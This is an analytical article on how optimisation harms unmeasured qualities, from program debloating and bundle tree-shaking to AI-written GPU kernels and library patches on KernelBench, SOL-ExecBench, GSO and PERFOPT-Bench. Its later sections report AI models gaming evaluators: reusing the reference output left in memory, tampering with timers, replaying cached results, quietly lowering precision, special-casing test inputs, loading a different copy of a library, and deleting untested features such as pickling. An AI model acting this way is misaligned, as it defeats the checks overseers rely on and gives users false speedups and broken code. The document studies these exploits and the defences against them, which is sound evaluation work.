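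Other researchers have changed the target metric. In *Program Debloating via Stochastic Optimization*, Xin, Kim and colleagues criticise most debloating techniques for focusing on size alone. Their tool, Debop, searches for programs that are small and give attackers few openings, but still handle a wide range of inputs.

*Improving Program Debloating with 1-DU Chain Minimality* (2024) presents a tool called RLDebloatDU and claims that it removes more known vulnerabilities than either Chisel or Razor without bringing back old ones. The project's notes on the paper report four program crashes each for Chisel and Razor, a worse result for Razor than its own developers had found. These comparisons come from the developers of competing tools, so they are weak evidence about which tool is best.

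Debloating with language models is more recent. In principle, a model could identify a bounds check as necessary even if no test triggers it. *Large Language Models-Aided Program Debloating* (2025) compares this approach with Chisel, Debop, Razor and several methods based on test coverage. The simplest of these removes every statement that the tests did not execute. Another uses a fuzzer to find inputs that crash the reduced program, then restores the code those inputs need. The evaluation normally uses held-out tests.

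### Does a smaller program make a safer one?

Developers of debloating tools have often measured security by counting *gadgets*. A gadget is a short sequence of machine instructions already in the program, ending in a return or an indirect jump or call, that an attacker can reuse. Modern systems often block code that an attacker has inserted, but an attacker who exploits a buffer overflow can get around this by making the program jump from one gadget to the next. Heo and colleagues report that Chisel removed 66.2% of the gadgets in their ten utilities.

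In *Is Less Really More?*, Brown and Pande (2019) argue that this count is a poor proxy for security, because an attacker needs only a few suitable gadgets and deleting source code can create new ones. In libcurl, a library for transferring data, removing eight lines from one function led the compiler to merge and reorder the remaining instructions, which eliminated one gadget and created two. Changed code can also produce accidental gadgets on x86 processors, where instructions vary in length and an attacker can start execution in the middle of one.

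Brown and Pande used Chisel and another tool, CARVE, to make 21 reduced versions of 13 software packages. All 21 had fewer gadgets than the originals. In 12, however, most of the remaining gadgets were new, and four of the 21 let an attacker perform types of operation that the original gadgets could not. The most heavily reduced version of libcurl had 40% fewer gadgets, but they covered 10 of the 11 types of operation needed for a practical attack, up from nine in the original.

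The study also found some benefits. In all nine programs that Chisel reduced, the remaining gadgets supported fewer types of operation than the original set. Debloating can also move gadgets to new addresses, so an attack written for the original program may fail on the debloated one.

Brown, Meily and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools* that counting the known vulnerabilities a tool removes is also unreliable. If a vulnerability is known, installing the patch is usually less work and less risky than debloating. If it is unknown, debloating removes it only if it is in code that the user doesn't need. That would be a benefit, but nobody can tell whether it has happened.

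Brown and colleagues later tested ten debloating tools on 20 programs, using 12 measures of performance, correctness and security. For programs of medium and high complexity, the tools produced a passable reduced version in only 22% of cases. The researchers also compared how the original and reduced programs behaved on a wide range of inputs, and judged that only 13% of all debloating attempts produced a sound and robust program. By their measures, debloating typically did not improve performance or security significantly.

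Even file size did not always improve. Chisel reduced simple programs to an average of 31.6% of their original file size, but medium-complexity programs stayed at 98.4% and the most complex at 100%. Razor made files larger on average because it leaves the old code in the file and prevents the processor from running it.

The same researchers created two of the ten tools, but one of these failed on every program, so there is little sign that they favoured their own work. They also specified which features the tools should keep. Users who supplied more thorough tests might get better results, although preparing them can take hours for a complex program.

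The risk of breaking a program is lower when a tool deletes only unreachable library code. Quach and colleagues removed more than 79% of the code in a standard set of Unix utilities and report that this did not affect functionality. The security benefit may also be smaller. Brown and colleagues point out that attackers can exploit a vulnerability in a function the program never calls only in extreme or contrived circumstances, though they may still be able to use the function's gadgets.

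### JavaScript bundles and API responses

Code and data sent over a network are also optimised for size. Peng and colleagues include JavaScript bundle size and bytes transferred among the standard measures of performance. A bundle combines a web application's modules into one file, and a smaller bundle reaches the user's browser sooner. The evidence of harm here is thin, because it consists mostly of practitioners' reports of individual failures, which do not show how often such failures occur.

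The usual way to shrink a bundle is *tree-shaking*, in which the build tool leaves out code that no other module uses. It looks mainly at imports and exports, the named functions and values that modules share. Some modules export nothing and do their work through *side effects*, which means that they change something elsewhere when they load. This invented module teaches a shop's website to display prices in yen:

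```js
// yen.js
import { formatters } from "./formatters.js";
formatters.yen = (amount) => "¥" + Math.round(amount);
```

The main program loads the module with the line `import "./yen.js"`. Build tools normally keep a module like this because running it might have an effect the program needs. But webpack, a widely used build tool, lets developers mark a whole package with `"sideEffects": false`, which allows it to drop any module with no used exports. If someone adds that setting to make the bundle smaller, webpack drops `yen.js` and Japanese customers get an error instead of a price. The project's tests may still pass, because developers often run them on the source files rather than the finished bundle.

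API responses, the data that one program returns to another over a network, can lose information in a similar way. Suppose a shop's server returns a list of 1,000 orders, and each order includes the text `"currency":"GBP",`. The shop's own website never reads this field, and no test checks it. Removing it saves 17 bytes per order, or 17,000 bytes for the list. A supplier's accounting program that reads the field may then stop working or treat the amounts as dollars.

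The server could instead compress the response, which works well on repeated text and keeps every field. Peng and colleagues note that compression saves bandwidth but makes the processor do more work. An optimiser set to minimise both might therefore still delete the field.

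## GPU kernels written to be fast

Compilers and debloating tools change or delete parts of a working program, but language models that write code for graphics processors often replace an operation's code completely. The correctness check then has to compare the outputs of two programs that may have no code in common.

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that carries out thousands of calculations at once, and large AI models run mostly on GPUs. In this field a *kernel* is a small program that performs one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices. Many developers build models in PyTorch, a Python library that supplies ready-made kernels for common operations. A specialist can sometimes write a faster kernel in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs, but few people have the skill, so researchers have tried to automate the work.

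### How a kernel earns its score

Much of this research uses KernelBench, a set of 250 problems that Ouyang and colleagues released in 2025. A hundred are single operations, another hundred are short chains of operations, and fifty are whole neural networks. Each problem includes a PyTorch program, the *reference*, which defines the right answer. An evaluator scores a new kernel in four steps:

1. It compiles the kernel.
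2. It fills the inputs with random numbers and runs both the reference and the kernel on them.
3. It checks that the kernel's output is close enough to the reference's.
4. It times both programs over several runs and calculates the kernel's speedup over the reference.

Step 3 allows small differences because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each calculation. A GPU splits a long sum into parts and may add them in a different order from the reference, so a correct kernel can differ in the last few digits. A common test accepts an output if

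|output − reference| ≤ a + r × |reference|

where a and r are small constants. With both set to 0.001 and a reference value of 2, the kernel can be wrong by up to 0.003.

The right tolerance is hard to choose because a strict one can reject correct kernels, while one that accepts ordinary rounding also accepts any other error of the same size. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) estimate that reordered sums in a chain of operations can produce errors of almost 0.0006 in a correct kernel, so they replaced KernelBench's default tolerance of 0.0001 with 0.001. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 99% of single-operation problems correctly at 0.001 and 83% at 0.0001.

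The standard test that Zhang and colleagues examined also covers a narrow range of inputs. The arrays always have the same size, and every input number lies between 0 and 1, so the test does not check how a kernel handles negative or large numbers.

### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that translates PyTorch operations into CUDA kernels and then searches for faster versions. In each round, several language models propose kernels, and the system tests and times them. It then shows the models up to five correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, as examples for the next attempt.

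Sakana claimed speedups of 10x to 100x for common PyTorch operations, as Halfacree (2025) reported in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. But in their technical report, *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported a median speedup of only 1.34x over all 250 KernelBench problems. They claimed 50x or more for a few operations, such as multiplication by a diagonal matrix.

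According to Halfacree, Sakana had already thrown out some early results because the system had reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run. Within days of publication, outsiders tested the kernels and found more problems. One user on X reported that the system made the code three times slower, according to *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, a news report reposted on the Kowatek blog. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, blamed a subtle bug in Sakana's code.

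By 24 February Sakana had apologised. It said the system had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code", which let it avoid the correctness check in some cases. Sakana also said the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI (2025) compared this to a system marking its own homework.

*KernelBench v0.1*, Stanford Scaling Intelligence's post about the benchmark's revision, describes an exploit of this type. The evaluator runs the reference first, which leaves the correct answer in the GPU's memory. It then runs a kernel that does nothing, reads the same region of memory for the kernel's output, finds the reference's answer and marks the kernel correct. The kernel is also very fast because it does nothing, so the evaluator wrongly gives it an excellent score.

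In September, Sakana's researchers published revised work, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran a new version of the system on the 200 KernelBench problems in the first two levels. The average speedup was 3.13x, but it fell to 1.49x when they excluded problems with known loopholes. Some kernels that cheated had passed the standard checks with apparent speedups of 50x to 120x. A few such results can raise an average a great deal while barely changing the median, which may be why the first report's median was close to the corrected figure.

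Lange and colleagues also built a stricter benchmark, which tries several starting states and input settings and measures time in more than one way. On this benchmark, their best kernels ran up to 2.5x as fast as PyTorch. Kernels for two simple operations mildly overfitted to the tests, losing some of their advantage on input sizes that the search had not used. A kernel for part of an image-recognition network kept its advantage on new sizes.

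The original kernels remain in a public archive, and *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) screened them before using their *KernelBench* results as a comparison. For each of 59 problems, the researchers reviewed the code of the fastest kernel that the archive listed as correct. If it gamed the benchmark or merely called PyTorch, they rejected it and reviewed the next fastest.

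### Training a model on its own speedups

Sakana's system used the score to choose between kernels. In reinforcement learning, the score is also the reward, so a model can learn to use a high-scoring trick more often.

*Kevin* (2025) describes a model trained in this way to write CUDA kernels over several attempts. The researchers treated each attempt as a separate training example. They also gave some credit to a slow kernel if it led to a faster one later, because the best solution may require several imperfect steps. They report that reward hacking was prevalent, and attribute this to the task being open-ended.

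Stanford Scaling Intelligence found that some models called an existing PyTorch or Nvidia routine instead of writing a kernel. An evaluator can reject code that contains no kernel, but other models wrote a kernel and never called it. The group warns that after developers close known exploits, new ones appear that are often harder to detect. It recommends that people inspect any high-scoring code, even if it has passed every automatic check.

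### What Nvidia's evaluator rejected

The most detailed count of such behaviour comes from Nvidia's *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), which collected 235 problems from 124 AI models and had coding agents work on them in rounds. Agents in each new round could see and build on all the valid solutions from earlier rounds. They could use only PyTorch and standard Python packages.

The evaluator rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total.

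| What the submission did | Rejected | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated in lower precision than the task required | 259 | 6.4% |
| Tampered with the timer | 134 | 3.3% |
| Moved work to a place the timer did not record | 100 | 2.5% |
| Stored the correct output and replayed it during timing | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other exploits | 29 | 0.7% |

Timer tampering replaces the function that reports the running time with one that returns a smaller number. Hidden work runs in a separate queue of GPU operations, and the timer stops before that queue has finished. Replaying relies on the evaluator running the kernel many times. The submission calculates the answer once, during the correctness check, and returns the stored copy during the timed runs. The remaining exploits included other ways of running work in parallel so that the timer did not measure it, and skipping the calculation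 after one successful check.

These are all false measurements, and the evaluator has a defence against each one. It checks that the timing functions have not changed, bans extra queues, and gives the kernel fresh copies of the inputs at new memory addresses each run. A language model also reads each submission before it runs, to look for tricks that are harder to detect automatically. The ban on extra queues rules out some legitimate techniques too, though Lin and colleagues expect the large operations in their benchmark to lose little.

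The count covers benchmark submissions and does not show how many such kernels reach real products. It also depends on the detectors, which can miss an exploit or reject a valid kernel.

Unlike the others in the table, the 259 kernels with lower precision should keep most of their speedup when timed again with a reliable clock.

### Calculating with fewer digits

Computers store fractional numbers in formats of different sizes. The standard 32-bit format, FP32, has 23 bits for the fractional part of a number, while the 16-bit formats FP16 and BF16 have 10 and 7. Switching from a 32-bit to a 16-bit format is one of the easiest ways to speed up a kernel, because the GPU moves half as much data and recent GPUs have special units that multiply 16-bit numbers much faster than 32-bit ones.

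The rejected submissions typically did an FP32 task in FP16 and converted the result back to FP32. The output then passes any check of its data type. The conversion does not restore the lost precision, but the values can still be close enough to the reference to fall within the test's tolerance.

This is a clear example of optimisation degrading an unmeasured property, in this case accuracy. Lin and colleagues nevertheless classify it as reward hacking, alongside timer tampering, because the task specified the precision.

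An error can be too small to fail a test and still matter. Many neural networks pass numbers through a series of layers, each of which adds a small correction to every number. Suppose a number starts at 1 and each layer adds 0.0004. Between 1 and 2, FP16 can store only multiples of 1/1024, so the next number after 1 is about 1.00098. The first layer's correct result, 1.0004, is closer to 1, so FP16 rounds it down to 1. The same happens at every later layer, so the number stays at 1.

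| Layers | Correct value | Value in FP16 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0004 | 1.0000 | 0.0004 |
| 10 | 1.0040 | 1.0000 | 0.0040 |
| 100 | 1.0400 | 1.0000 | 0.0400 |

The evaluator tests the kernel on a single layer with a tolerance of 0.001, so an error of 0.0004 passes. In a network with 100 such layers, the final error is 0.04, or 40 times the tolerance, and the kernel has lost the entire correction that the layers were supposed to make.

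Errors in real networks often grow more slowly than this. The example rounds in the same direction every time, but errors in random directions partly cancel out. Over 100 layers, random errors would typically add up to about 10 times the error of one layer, or 0.004 here. Some networks reduce earlier errors as they compute. Zhang and colleagues describe a kernel for a network that processes a sequence step by step. The kernel started from zeros and the reference started from random numbers, but after 512 steps their outputs differed by less than 0.001.

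Engineers also choose lower precision deliberately. BF16 is the main format in 107 of Nvidia's 235 problems, because it is accurate enough for many uses. Lin and colleagues accept it even in some FP32 tasks, if the inputs and outputs keep the required format and the result meets a tight tolerance. To set the tolerance for most problems, they ran the reference repeatedly on random inputs, measured how much its results varied and added a margin of 25%, so the permitted error depends on the operation. They did not measure how the rejected kernels would have affected the output of a complete model, so their 259 cases of lowered precision do not show how often this would have caused harm.

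### A fairer baseline and hidden inputs

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues at Meta and Stanford used KernelBench to test whether kernels written by seven recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, beat PyTorch. Each model wrote five solutions per problem without feedback, and the fastest correct one counted. The researchers dropped three faulty problems and made two changes to the scoring.

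The new baseline was a faster version of PyTorch. Nvidia's recent GPUs can multiply FP32 matrices in a mode called TF32, which uses only 10 of the 23 fractional bits and is much faster. PyTorch users can switch it on with one line of code, but the standard KernelBench comparison leaves it off. Suppose a multiplication takes PyTorch 10 ms with TF32 off and 5 ms with it on, and a model's kernel takes 6 ms because it uses TF32. The kernel's speedup is 1.67x over the slow baseline but 0.83x over the fast one, so it is slower than what the user could already get from PyTorch.

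The researchers also added hidden tests. Each kernel had to give correct results on the original inputs and on those inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1.

| GPT-5.5 on | Standard scoring | Both changes |
|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 1.37x | 0.90x |
| Chains of operations | 1.67x | 0.85x |
| All problems | 1.43x | 0.88x |

These are geometric means, a type of average suited to ratios, over the problems the model solved correctly. No model averaged 1x or more at any difficulty level. GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on 53% of the problems, but its slower kernels outweighed those gains.

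Most of the fall in measured speedup came from the change of baseline. For chains of operations, enabling TF32 in the baseline reduced the speedup from 1.67x to 0.88x without the hidden tests, which reduced it only slightly more. The hidden tests had a larger effect on single operations, where they cut the speedup from 1.37x to 1.17x before the baseline was changed. The new baseline cut at least one model's speedup by half or more on 23.6% of the 250 problems, and the hidden tests exposed at least one faulty kernel on 14%.

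Much of the apparent speedup therefore came from lower-precision arithmetic, which also accounted for the largest group of rejections at Nvidia. Nvidia's evaluator may reject a kernel for using it, whereas Zhang and colleagues let the baseline use it too. They consider the loss of accuracy from TF32 negligible when a neural network is only producing outputs, and most users would probably agree. Whether lower precision counts as a hidden loss of quality depends on what the owner needs, and cannot be judged from the speedup alone.

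### What the hidden inputs found

The highest speedup in the study, 374x, came from GPT-5.5's solution for ReLU, an operation that replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others unchanged. All the standard test inputs are positive, so the correct output is the same as the input. The solution checked whether the input had exactly the size used in the test and, if so, returned it unchanged. For any other size, it ran a proper kernel. Multiplying the inputs by −1 exposed the shortcut. Testing other sizes, as Sakana's revised benchmark does, would not have found it.

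Another failure looks more like ordinary bad engineering. A program can calculate the variance of a set of numbers, which measures how spread out they are, by subtracting the average from each number, squaring the differences and averaging those squares. This requires two passes over the data. A shortcut that subtracts the square of the average from the average of the squares needs only one. The two methods are mathematically equal, but the shortcut can give badly wrong results on a computer.

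For the numbers 10.1, 10.2 and 10.3, the average of the squares is 104.0467 and the square of the average is 104.04. The variance is the difference, 0.0067. A computer that keeps five significant digits would round 104.0467 to 104.05 and get 0.01, which is 50% too high. The longer method avoids this error by squaring each number's difference from the average, which is −0.1, 0 or 0.1.

GPT-5.5 used the shortcut in a kernel for one of the chained problems. On the standard inputs, its error was below 0.0001. The largest error rose to 0.236 when the researchers tripled the inputs and to 0.089 when they divided them by 100. The original test does not include such inputs, so this loss of accuracy also goes undetected. Zhang and colleagues point out that the models keep using the unstable formula because it reads memory fewer times.

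The hidden tests also missed some faults. The researchers had two language models review the 453 kernels that were still faster than the new baseline, then checked by hand the six that both flagged. They judged two to be legitimate and four to be exploits. One exploit averaged a loss, a measure of prediction error, over a table of about a billion random numbers. It matched each row with the wrong target values, but the average came out almost the same because there were so many random numbers. Multiplying all the inputs by a constant doesn't reveal this kind of mistake.

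The label "exploit" is debatable for another kernel, which computed running products of long lists of numbers. It stopped multiplying once the product reached zero and filled in the remaining results with zeros. The researchers count this as an exploit because products of numbers below 1 soon become too small for FP32 and round to zero, which made the kernel very fast on the test inputs. But zero times any finite number is still zero, so the kernel's answers are correct unless an infinite or invalid value appears later in the list. The main problem is that the speedup would disappear on other data.

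When the researchers removed the test inputs from the instructions for the four problems, the models no longer produced the exploits. They did not do this for the whole benchmark, partly because knowing the input sizes legitimately helps in writing a fast kernel. For example, a compiler can produce faster code for a loop with a fixed length of 64 than for one whose length can vary. This makes it hard to hide the information that helps a model cheat without also hiding information that helps it optimise.

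Zhang and colleagues also measured memory use, which KernelBench does not measure. GPT-5.5's correct kernels increased peak memory use on 28% of problems. A kernel that runs twice as fast but needs three times the memory could prevent a large model from fitting on its GPU.

Many gains survived. One GPT-5.5 kernel combined seven steps of an operation called GELU into one, so the GPU no longer had to write each intermediate result to memory and read it back. It ran 8.5x as fast as PyTorch, used less than half the memory and passed all the hidden tests. When the researchers repeated the study in BF16, where PyTorch uses the fast units by default, GPT-5.5's kernels averaged a 1.63x speedup on chains of operations. An agent that could compile, time and revise its kernels would probably have done better, although feedback from the tests would also have given it more chances to exploit them.

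### Comparing a time with the limits of the hardware

A GPU can perform only so many calculations per second and move only so much data. For any operation, this gives a minimum running time:

minimum time = max(calculations ÷ calculation speed, data ÷ memory speed)

The formula uses the larger of the two times because a GPU can calculate and move data at the same time but has to finish both. Stanford Scaling Intelligence gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 BF16 matrices on an Nvidia H100. The operation needs about 137 billion calculations, which take 0.138 ms at the chip's maximum rate of 990 trillion per second. Reading both matrices and writing the result moves about 96 megabytes, which takes 0.029 ms at 3.35 terabytes per second. The minimum is therefore 0.138 ms, so if a kernel appears to finish in 0.05 ms, either the measurement is wrong or the kernel has not done the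 work.

The same calculation would have revealed GPT-5.5's ReLU shortcut even without negative test inputs. The test array holds about 1.6 billion FP32 numbers, so a kernel has to read and write about 12.9 gigabytes in total. The H200 GPU used in the study moves 4.8 terabytes per second, so this takes at least about 2.7 ms. A genuine 374x speedup would require PyTorch to take at least a second, but PyTorch takes only about 7 ms for KernelBench's ReLU problem on the older H100.

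Lin and colleagues calculate the limit from the sizes of the inputs, not their values, so a kernel that exploits some regularity in the data could legitimately beat it. The three KernelBench problems that Zhang and colleagues dropped are an extreme case, because their output is zero for any input. GPT-5.5 detected this and returned zeros, with speedups of 34x, 71x and 235x. Its answers were correct, and the fault was in the problems. The limit also depends on the number format, because a GPU can finish sooner in FP16 than in FP32. Nvidia's evaluator therefore flags a time below the limit for a review of both the submission and the calculation.

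A run time above the limit does not show that a kernel is correct, because a kernel that has lost precision or reads the wrong row of a table can still take a plausible amount of time.

Lin and colleagues also use the limit as a target for the optimiser. Their score replaces the speedup with

S = 1 ÷ (1 + (T − L) ÷ (B − L))

where T is the kernel's time, B is the baseline's time and L is the hardware limit. If the baseline takes 100 ms and the limit is 50 ms, a kernel that also takes 100 ms scores 0.5, one that takes 75 ms scores 0.67, and one that reaches 50 ms scores 1. A slow baseline can make a speedup look impressive even if the kernel is far from the limit. In Nvidia's tests, some kernels were 10 times as fast as PyTorch and still took more than 10 times the minimum. The agents' accepted solutions had a median score of 0.732 against the PyTorch reference, which corresponds to closing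 about 63% of the gap between PyTorch and the hardware limit.

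## Faster libraries and servers that lose behaviour

A software library offers hundreds of operations, whereas a kernel performs one. The library's users also rely on behaviour they seldom think about, such as being able to save an object and load it again. An optimiser that speeds up one operation can break another that the tests don't cover.

### GSO: matching an expert's speedup

Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2025) built *GSO* (Global Software Optimization), a benchmark of 102 tasks based on real cases in which expert developers made open-source software faster. The tasks come from 10 codebases, including the data-analysis library Pandas and the image library Pillow. To find them, the researchers used a language model to search each project's history for changes that seemed to improve performance, and to write tests that run realistic workloads. They ran these tests on the code before and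 after each change, kept the changes that produced a significant speedup, and reviewed those by hand.

The agent receives the code from before the expert's change and one performance test as an example of how people use the code. Under the prompt, which Epoch AI's *GSO* page reproduces, the agent must keep the repository "functionally equivalent to the original" and avoid optimising only for the inputs in the example. The agent has up to three hours. The evaluator then runs all the tests for that task, which time the new code and check its outputs.

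An attempt succeeds if it passes the correctness checks and reaches at least 95% of the expert's speed. If the expert cut an operation from 10 seconds to 2, the agent's version can take at most about 2.1 seconds (2 ÷ 0.95).

Most tasks have several performance tests, so the evaluator has to combine their speedups into one number. It uses the harmonic mean:

S = n ÷ (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/sₙ)

where n is the number of tests and s₁ to sₙ are the speedups. Shetty and colleagues give the example of a patch that makes one test 1,000 times as fast and another 10 times slower, which are speedups of 1,000 and 0.1. The geometric mean, a common alternative, would be 10, while the harmonic mean is about 0.2. An agent therefore can't make up for a severe slowdown in one test with an enormous gain in another. This protects only the operations that the tests run.

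In the first results, from May 2025, every model succeeded on fewer than 5% of tasks. The best model, Claude 4.0, passed the correctness checks in about 70% of its attempts, so most of its patches worked but were too slow. On the *GSO* website, Shetty, Jain and colleagues report that OpenAI's o4-mini made "lazy" optimisations in 30% of its attempts, such as changing compiler settings that were already good or adding a fast path for particular inputs.

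The same model also made a real improvement to Pillow. The library counted the frames in a TIFF image file by loading them one at a time. The model's version followed the pointers from each frame to the next and skipped the image data, which made the operation about 4.2 times as fast.

### A Pydantic object that can't be saved

Pydantic is a Python library that checks whether data have the types a programmer declared. The programmer can write a generic model, a template with one type left open, and then create versions for particular types, such as `MyModel[int]` for whole numbers.

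Python programs often save objects to disk, or send them to another process, by *pickling* them, which converts them to bytes. For the object's class, the bytes record only its name and module, not its code. Pickling fails if Python can't find the class in that module, so whenever Pydantic creates a class such as `MyModel[int]`, it registers the class by name in the module that requested it.

This registration was slow because Pydantic identified the module by collecting details of every function call in progress, although it needed only one. The developers fixed this by fetching that call directly and left the rest of the registration unchanged.

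One of Google's Gemini models instead deleted the registration, along with a check for two models with the same name. Creating a model became almost instant, and the patch passed the benchmark's tests because none of them pickled an object. With the patch, a user who tries to pickle a `MyModel[int]` object gets an error because Python cannot find the class.

The prompt required equivalent behaviour, but the score depended only on the tests, so it did not reflect the loss of pickling. The deletion was also unnecessary, because the developers' version removed the slow step and kept pickling.

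The error at least alerts the user to the problem, though perhaps only when the program tries to save its results at the end of a long calculation.

### Checking three positions out of five

Hugging Face Datasets is a library for handling the data used to train AI models. Its users can select rows from a table by number. If the row numbers are contiguous (each is one more than the last), the library can take a single slice of the table. This is about 100 times as fast as fetching the rows one by one, so it is useful to check whether a selection is contiguous.

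The expert's version compares the whole list of row numbers with a counter once, when the user makes the selection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced this with a check of only the first, middle and last positions. For a list of five numbers that starts with f, the check requires the middle number to be f + 2 and the last to be f + 4.

The benchmark tested contiguous, reversed and random selections. The table shows an invented example of each, followed by the list that GSO's developers used to demonstrate the fault.

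| Rows requested | Last = first + 4? | Middle = first + 2? | Method chosen | Rows returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | yes | yes | slice | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 | no | no | one by one | 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 |
| 2, 9, 5, 0, 8 | no | no | one by one | 2, 9, 5, 0, 8 |
| 0, 1, 2, 7, 4 | yes | yes | slice | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 |

In the last case the first, middle and last numbers are 0, 2 and 4, as they would be in a contiguous list. The library therefore takes a slice of five rows starting at row 0, and the user gets row 3 instead of row 7, with no error message.

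A test that selects rows at random is very unlikely to reveal this. If it picks five row numbers from a table of 1,000, the chance that the middle and last numbers both fit is about one in a million. But real selections are often nearly in order. Suppose a user selects rows 0 to 999 of a larger table and replaces one faulty row with another from elsewhere. The check detects the replacement only if it is at one of the three positions. At any of the other 997, the code returns the faulty row.

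This patch is closer to overfitting than to a hidden side effect, because it gives wrong answers in the operation that the agent was optimising. Overfitted programs usually annoy their users, who then complain, but here the user receives a plausible table with one wrong row and may never notice the error.

Two patches to NumPy, Python's main library for numerical work, raised the score in other ways. OpenAI's o3 made the tests load a different copy of NumPy from the one it was supposed to optimise, so the measurement was false. GPT-5 replaced the exponential function with a wrapper that looked up answers in a table for 16-bit numbers. Other number formats ran no faster, and the wrapper dropped some of the function's normal behaviour.

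### A language model as judge

All these patches passed the correctness tests, so the GSO team added a second check, HackDetector, in November 2025. *Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them* (Shetty and Jain, 2025) describes the method. For each patch, HackDetector gives GPT-5 the tests, the expert's patch, the agent's patch and a rubric that briefly lists what counts as a real improvement and what counts as gaming the benchmark. It prompts GPT-5 several times for a verdict with reasons and uses the majority verdict. If four of five verdicts are "hack", it labels the patch a hack with a confidence of 0.8.

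The team applied this to patches from the leading models of 2025:

| Patches that the detector judged to be hacks | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| All, whether or not they passed the correctness tests | 30% on average |
| Those that passed the correctness tests | 18% on average, up to 30% for models such as o3 |
| Those that also reached 95% of the expert's speed | 1–5% |

The post uses the figure of 30% in two ways. According to the summary, "up to 30%" of a model's attempts are hacks that the correctness tests miss. In the results, 30% is the average rate of all hacks, including those the tests caught. Both can be true, because the first describes the worst models and the second is an average. The average rate of undetected hacks is 18%, so quoting 30% as the usual rate overstates it.

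The last row of the table is lower because crude tricks seldom make a program as fast as an expert's careful work does. The speed requirement therefore removed most of the hacks, although it was not designed to. A company that accepted any patch that passed its tests and made the program somewhat faster would lack this protection, so its situation would be closer to the second row.

The detector's label covers false measurements such as the substituted copy of NumPy, overfitting such as the three-position check, and lost features such as pickling. The post does not break down the rates by type, so the rates do not show how many patches removed something that users needed. It also gives no error rate for the detector. The team refined the detector by checking hundreds of detected hacks by hand, which helps to correct false alarms but reveals little about the hacks it misses. Shetty and Jain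 acknowledge that it can be surprisingly unclear what counts as a hack.

A hack rate of 1–5% matters because the models' scores were also low. Five per cent of 102 tasks is about five tasks, which is about as many as Kimi K2 solved in total. When the team deducted the detected hacks, Kimi K2 fell from fifth to tenth place on the leaderboard and o3 from second to sixth.

Scores have risen a lot since then. Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to reach 25%, according to GSO's winter 2025 update. By July 2026, Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO* page listed Claude Opus 4.7 at 44.1%, Claude Opus 4.6 at 42.4% in its high setting, and GPT-5.5 at 40.2%. The lab took these results from GSO's official reports and does not mention any deduction for hacks. GSO's own leaderboard has a separate "Hack-Adjusted" column, which is better for comparing models. The rates of 18% and 1–5% are for 2025 models, and newer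 models may hack more or less often.

### Specialising for a workload or for the benchmark

The three-position check was wrong for some inputs. A patch that gives the right answers but is fast only on the benchmark's data is harder to judge, because deliberately specialising a program is often good practice. In *profile-guided optimisation*, for example, a compiler uses a record of a typical run to make the program's most common operations fastest.

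In *PERFOPT-Bench*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish this loss of behaviour from exploiting a benchmark. They tested seven combinations of a language model and an agent framework, the software that lets the model edit files and run commands. Each combination worked on 12 C programs that the researchers had deliberately made slow. The agents could see a test script, but the evaluator also ran hidden correctness tests.

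Some of the first speedups were far larger than ordinary optimisation could explain. The researchers read the agents' records and found seven cases of shortcuts among the 84 combinations of agent and task. In one representative case, the agent worked out how the validation code tested the program, inferred patterns in the data, and rewrote the program to fit them. It did not change the validation code.

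An invented example, based on one of the rules that the researchers later added, shows the difference. A program stores numbers under keys and looks them up again. The benchmark stores one million records, and in each record the value happens to be twice the key. An optimiser could speed this up in at least three ways:

| Rewrite | Benchmark's data | One million records with other values | Ten million records with other values |
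|---|---|---|---|
| Use a faster search method | fast, correct | fast, correct | fast, correct |
| Reserve memory for one million records in advance | fast, correct | fast, correct | slower, correct |
| Store nothing, and double the key to get the value | fast, correct | wrong | wrong |

The second rewrite specialises the code for an owner who always has about a million records. An owner with more records loses some speed but still gets correct answers. The third rewrite no longer does the required task.

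Cui and colleagues count a gain if it persists when the benchmark runs on different but equivalent data. The third rewrite clearly fails this test. Whether the second passes depends on whether ten million records are "equivalent" to one million, which only the program's owner can decide. The researchers accept that the boundary varies from case to case. The same change may be a sound specialisation for one workload and a shortcut for another.

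They then rewrote the task descriptions to rule out the shortcuts. Among other things, the new rules forbid agents from hard-coding answers or data sizes and from interfering with the timing functions, and they require a lookup to return the value that the program stored. The researchers also warned agents that the final evaluation may use a different benchmark and random tests. They discarded the seven results and reran the affected tasks, which gave a valid result in six cases.

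The largest speedup from a shortcut had been 492.8x, while the six valid results ranged from no improvement to 13.1x. On one task, a solver for sparse systems of equations (systems in which most coefficients are zero), two agents had used the same kind of shortcut, producing the expected answers without calculating them. Under the new rules, the GPT-5.5 agent reached 13.1x legitimately, while the Kimi K2.6 agent achieved no speedup. A high score from a shortcut is therefore very weak evidence of whether an agent could have done the real work.

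Seven in 84 is probably too low, because the researchers looked mainly at suspiciously large speedups and could have missed a shortcut that gave a believable 5x. The figure is also rough, because they ran each combination only once and a single expert reviewed the doubtful cases. They saw shortcuts most often in agents based on GPT-5.5 and found no comparable evidence for GLM-5.1 or DeepSeek-V4 Pro, but they describe this as an impression from a limited audit.

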